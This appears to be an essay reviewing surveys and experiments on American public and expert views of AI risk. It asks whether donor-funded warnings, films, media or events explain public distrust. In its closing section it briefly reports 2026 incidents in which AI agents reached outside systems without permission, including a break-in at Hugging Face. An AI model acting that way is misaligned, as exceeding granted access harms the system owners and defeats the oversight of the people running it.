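People who work on AI are much more hopeful about it than the public, and some of them also take the worst outcomes more seriously. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts, conducted in the second half of 2024. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 11% of the public.

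Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect, but only 36% of women did. More men than women work in AI, so the profession's optimism partly reflects its male majority. Experts also know more about AI and have careers that depend on it, and the survey doesn't show how much each contributes to their optimism.

Unlike the polls of the public, a survey by the research project AI Impacts asked about both extremes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey asked them to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, from "extremely good" (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). This is close to asking for the probabilities of utopia and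 dystopia.

Most of the researchers (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Many researchers therefore considered both visions possible but gave them different weights. A poll that asked them to choose a side would have hidden most of this.

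The median researcher put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. But researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer a long survey on its future, and being good at building AI does not make someone good at predicting its effects on society.

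Skilled forecasters give lower numbers than AI specialists. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. Superforecasters have proved themselves on questions that resolve within a year or two, so it is unclear how well they can predict events as far off as 2100.

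All three studies predate the systems of 2025 and 2026, so they are a poor guide to what experts think now. They show that until 2024 typical specialists expected AI to do more good than harm, contrary to the idea that most specialists share a dark forecast. Typical specialists also saw a risk of catastrophe that most people would not accept from any other technology.

### Fearing AI and using it

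Americans have taken up chatbots quickly while saying they are worried about them. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. The increase is less certain because the pollsters changed the question's wording between those years, but ChatGPT alone had reached 44% of adults.

Most of the evidence suggests that people use chatbots because they find them useful, and that this use neither shows support for AI nor contradicts what they tell pollsters. About three in five chatbot users say that chatbots help their productivity, and few say they hurt it. Only about one in six say that chatbots make them happier. People use chatbots mainly to look things up and to do tasks at work. A person who gets a quicker answer to a tax question learns very little about whether AI will end poverty or take over the government.

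People also don't need to trust AI to use it. Quinnipiac University found that 51% of respondents had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Some use isn't much of a choice. Employers may expect it, and search engines now put AI summaries above their results, where 60% of adults read them. Even someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone has little reason to give up a chatbot, because one person's boycott would not slow AI development.

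Heavy users of AI are more hopeful than other people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center divided its summer sample by how often people had used AI in the past month. Among those who had never used it, 9% expected a positive effect on the country and 54% a negative one. Among those who had used it many times or almost every day, 29% expected a positive effect and 29% a negative one. In this last group, 16% expected a very positive effect and 13% a very negative one. The group had 483 people and a margin of error of about six points, so the survey shows only that its utopians and dystopians, if those labels fit, are about equally numerous.

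The link between using AI and being hopeful about it may arise because use makes people more hopeful, or because people who already like AI use it more. Young adults' views count against the first explanation. Adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI, yet 48% of them told Gottfried and colleagues that they expected it to harm society, a higher share than in any older group.

Frequent users of AI are also more hopeful than non-users about its effects in some areas, but about as worried in others. In the Annenberg surveys, 72% of heavy users expected AI to improve medical research, compared with 31% of non-users, and heavy users were three times as likely to expect it to improve education. But 57% of heavy users expected it to be bad for jobs, as did 58% of non-users, and the two groups were equally worried about privacy.

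## What moves public opinion

In November 2025 David Sacks claimed that rich donors had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI by paying for warnings about it. He relied partly on Weiss-Blatt's count of their money. According to Roytburg, he also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed the difference on "propaganda money".

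The comparison is weak evidence. Its percentages match those in the 2024 Ipsos survey, whose Chinese respondents are not typical of China's population. Sacks would also have to explain why the Dutch were as doubtful as Americans in the same survey.

Sacks could still be right about the United States. If funded warnings created the distrust, people who read such warnings should become more negative about AI, and concern should have risen along with the spending. The main rival explanations are frightening films, real events and people's own experience of AI.

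### What happens when people read a warning

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms, such as biased systems, misinformation and lost jobs. The results also show how much a warning changes its readers' minds.

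Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of The New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later experiments also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

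The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average rating. An asterisk marks a change that could be due to chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four would appear significant by chance alone.

| What participants rated | Scale | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
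|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 10 | | | +0.31* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | | +0.12* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 10 | | | +0.14* |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Seriousness of present harms | 1 to 10 | | −0.42* | +0.11* |

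The warnings did change beliefs about their own subject. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 readers in 100 moving up one step and the rest staying where they were. This effect is modest, and it was even smaller as a share of the scale when people had ten points to choose from. The warnings had no reliable effect on worry about present harms. In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, including participants who had read nothing.

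This counts against Sacks's argument, because Americans mostly complain about lost jobs, misinformation and privacy, and headlines about extinction did little to increase those worries. But experiments with a few headlines can't show the effect of years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions of AI, adds that the experiments leave open whether warnings about extinction affect institutions, funding and regulators. Donors might have had little effect on voters but a large effect on Senate staff, which would be a serious criticism of them, though a different one from Sacks's.

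A smaller experiment gives him more support. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI as if it were human changes what people think of it, and found little or no immediate effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all within one session, they gave another group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles, including a claim that AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The 97 Americans who read it and passed a comprehension test came away with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing.

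Hou and colleagues express the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses fit the data. For views of AI's effect on society, a real change fitted the answers about 147,000 times better than no change. The Bayes factor measures the evidence that opinions moved, not how far they moved. Views about whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed, and the results on losing control of AI were inconclusive.

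The question about AI's effect on society resembles what pollsters ask, so this is the best evidence that alarming articles can lower people's general opinion of AI. Unlike the researchers in the Zurich experiments, Hou and colleagues didn't compare the change in these readers with the change in a control group, so part of it may come from people guessing what the researchers expected. The researchers also paid people to read carefully. Outside a laboratory, most people who come across a warning can scroll past it, as the 8,000 views of ControlAI's own videos suggest.

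The evidence on hopeful messages is much thinner. Hoes and Gilardi included them, but their article gives effect sizes only for the warnings, and Hou and colleagues did not test any. So it is unclear whether five headlines about cancer drugs would move opinion as much as five about extinction. Both teams also measured opinions soon after people read the messages, and neither describes a follow-up weeks later. If the effect fades by the next morning, warnings could have produced years of distrust only if people kept seeing new ones.

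### The warnings that campaigners now prefer

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that three years of prominent warnings about extinction did not lead to mass mobilisation, and that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead. Trippenbach, Scala and their colleagues work mostly for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation.

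In October 2025, 1,063 Americans judged 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth of six.

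Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to psychology: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things they can relate to themselves. The survey didn't test these explanations, and a simpler one is that many people think extinction is unlikely. The ranking also depends on the wording of individual messages. The mental health theme had only three, and one about a chatbot therapist pulled down its average.

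Choosing the most compelling of four messages is also different from being persuaded by it. A message could rank first in every comparison and persuade nobody, and the lowest-ranked message might still frighten some readers. The survey does show which warnings people are readiest to accept, and those aren't the ones that made the donors famous. This weakens Sacks's case up to 2025 but could strengthen a later version of it, because Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about jobs and children will create demand for rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. If campaigners follow their advice, funded warnings will become harder to tell from ordinary complaints.

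### Films and television

Hollywood might seem more likely than philanthropy to sway public opinion about AI, since far more people have seen *The Terminator* than have read a report by MIRI. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young tested this idea in an experiment on weapons that choose their own targets, a subject of both fiction and policy. They published the experiment in 2018 and describe it on the political science site Good Authority.

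Carpenter and Young asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them. Neither the reminder nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole.

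People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had just been thinking about the films. These fans were a small part of the sample. The experiment measured only the effect of a reminder, and a lifetime of films might have a larger one. It also doesn't show that the films caused the fans' opposition, because people who already worry about machines may enjoy stories about them.

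Carpenter has also answered a charge much like Sacks's, that campaigners against these weapons invented a name to frighten the public. People supported a ban just as much when the question used the neutral term. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". The name did seem to affect media coverage, so a slogan may influence journalists without changing public opinion.

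Surveys about AI in general have found the opposite. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that Americans who watched more science fiction were more supportive of AI. Nader and colleagues (2022) also found that science-fiction viewing predicted attitudes to AI. *The Future of Farming* (Bingaman and Tellesen, 2025) found that Californians who watched a lot of science fiction were more supportive of AI in agriculture. A fan can consistently support AI in general and oppose arming it. These findings are correlations, though, and people who like technology probably choose to watch more science fiction.

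Even a frightening film may make a technology attractive. The science-communication scholar David Kirby credits *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror story about virtual reality, with creating enthusiasm for the real technology. Psychologists found something similar in an experiment with a full-length film that had a humanoid robot in a main role. Viewers came away with a clearer idea of what such robots were, which was associated with more willingness to buy or use one. The results still held two weeks later, and few other experiments have shown a lasting effect.

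In three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical and even violent political action, but did not reduce their trust in politics. The stories were about dystopias in general, so the result doesn't show how people would feel about AI, but it is a reason to doubt that grim fiction necessarily makes people distrustful.

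Vicsek and Pinter suggest a different role for fiction, based on the sociologist William Gamson's idea that people use media content in conversation but don't necessarily take their opinions from it. This fits the Budapest students, who found bad futures easier to describe but didn't expect them to happen. Films may therefore shape how people talk about a fear that has other causes.

The effects of films about AI are hard to measure because most people have seen at least one, and those who have seen none are too unusual to make a good comparison group. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), 19% of respondents had seen none of several such films.

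### News, social media and using AI

The available surveys link more media exposure to more positive views of AI, the opposite of what we would expect if alarming coverage had created the distrust. Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 American adults and found that those who saw more information about AI in the media supported it more strongly, especially if they were angry about AI or had little hope for it. Hearing about AI from other people made no significant difference. Li and Zheng's *Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI* (2024), a two-wave survey of 5,110 people, found that social media use predicted more positive attitudes to algorithms, facial recognition and driverless cars.

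Interviewing the same people twice helps to show whether their media use or their opinions came first, but people who spend a lot of time online may differ from others in many ways. Measures of total media exposure also combine product reviews with predictions of doom. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, reports that people who understood AI less were more susceptible to negative coverage. Donors who wanted to frighten the public would therefore have done best to reach people who knew little about AI, but those people seldom read think-tank reports.

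Personal experience with chatbots also explains the distrust poorly. Frequent users are more hopeful than people who have never tried AI, so bad experiences with the tools can't be the main source of hostility. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares American surveys from 2024 and 2025 and finds that views of AI research did not improve as more people took up the tools. The survey team concluded that the negativity was more than a passing panic about something new.

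People also experience AI through work, where their worries have so far exceeded its effects. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 57% were concerned about AI's effect on employment. The foundation that employs two of them conducted the survey. Many Americans worried even though unemployment was 4.2%. Women and people with lower incomes were more concerned about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues connect this with other research showing that poorer people trust institutions less, and suggest that AI has become part of a wider sense that the system works against them. If so, some distrust of AI began as distrust of employers, governments and technology companies, and better publicity for AI would not remove it.

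### When concern rose

The dates are hard to reconcile with Sacks's explanation. By Pew's measure, most of the rise in American concern about AI came between 2022 and 2023, but the largest increases in AI safety funding came in 2025 and 2026.

The grants may still have had an effect, since they can take years to produce articles and videos, and concern might have fallen after 2023 without them. But if the grants only kept concern from falling, they did not create it.

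The strongest evidence for Sacks's view comes from 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, which depends on large donations, called for a six-month pause in its open letter. In May the Center for AI Safety compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement. Both organisations work on the risks that donors in this field care about, and both got a great deal of coverage.

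However, ChatGPT had come out only months before and could have caused both the coverage and the concern. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) similarly argues that ChatGPT is the simplest explanation for why investment in AI and worry about extinction grew together. A letter about AI would probably have attracted much less notice a year earlier. Heads of AI companies also signed the May statement, so the warning did not come only from people funded by grants. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite both documents, so few people seem to have looked further into the warnings.

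Fear of extinction is also older than the surge in funding. *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 report by Paul Brewer and two doctoral students, found that more than half of Americans already worried that AI might eventually threaten the human race. In YouGov's 2023 poll, slightly fewer than half were concerned about this. The questions differ too much to establish a fall, but the results give no sign of a rise. General pessimism, however, has grown. In 2020 a small percentage of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good, and by 2026 about 40% did, even in polls that offered a middle answer. Concern has therefore shown less growth on extinction, the donors' own subject, than on the subjects they mostly left to others.

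Concern about jobs better matches the timing of changes in opinion after 2023. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce employment kept growing while general concern stayed level, and adults under 30, many of whom are looking for their first job, became more worried overall. Early research suggested that AI was affecting entry-level work. But young people also watch the most online video, so the paid creators described earlier could have contributed to their worry. Many of the best-known predictions of job losses came from company leaders such as Altman and Amodei, rather than from paid creators.

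Particular events have moved attention quickly. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after newspapers reported on suicides that families linked to chatbots. More curiosity need not mean more distrust, but years of warnings about the future had produced no such response. Data centre construction had a narrower effect. Opposition to it grew in 2026, while expectations of AI's effect on the country stayed much the same.

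The 2026 incidents in which AI agents reached outside systems without permission came too late to explain the distrust Sacks described. Pew finished even its 2026 survey before the July break-in at Hugging Face. Most voters in CBS's November exit poll thought AI would do more harm than good, but so did most adults in Quinnipiac's March poll. Because the polls surveyed different groups, comparing them could miss a small rise. Coxon's resignation and the panic over extinction came in September, so even a clear rise that autumn would have had at least two possible causes. Repeating Pew's question in 2027 would give a cleaner test, because its June 2026 figure is the last from before the break-in.
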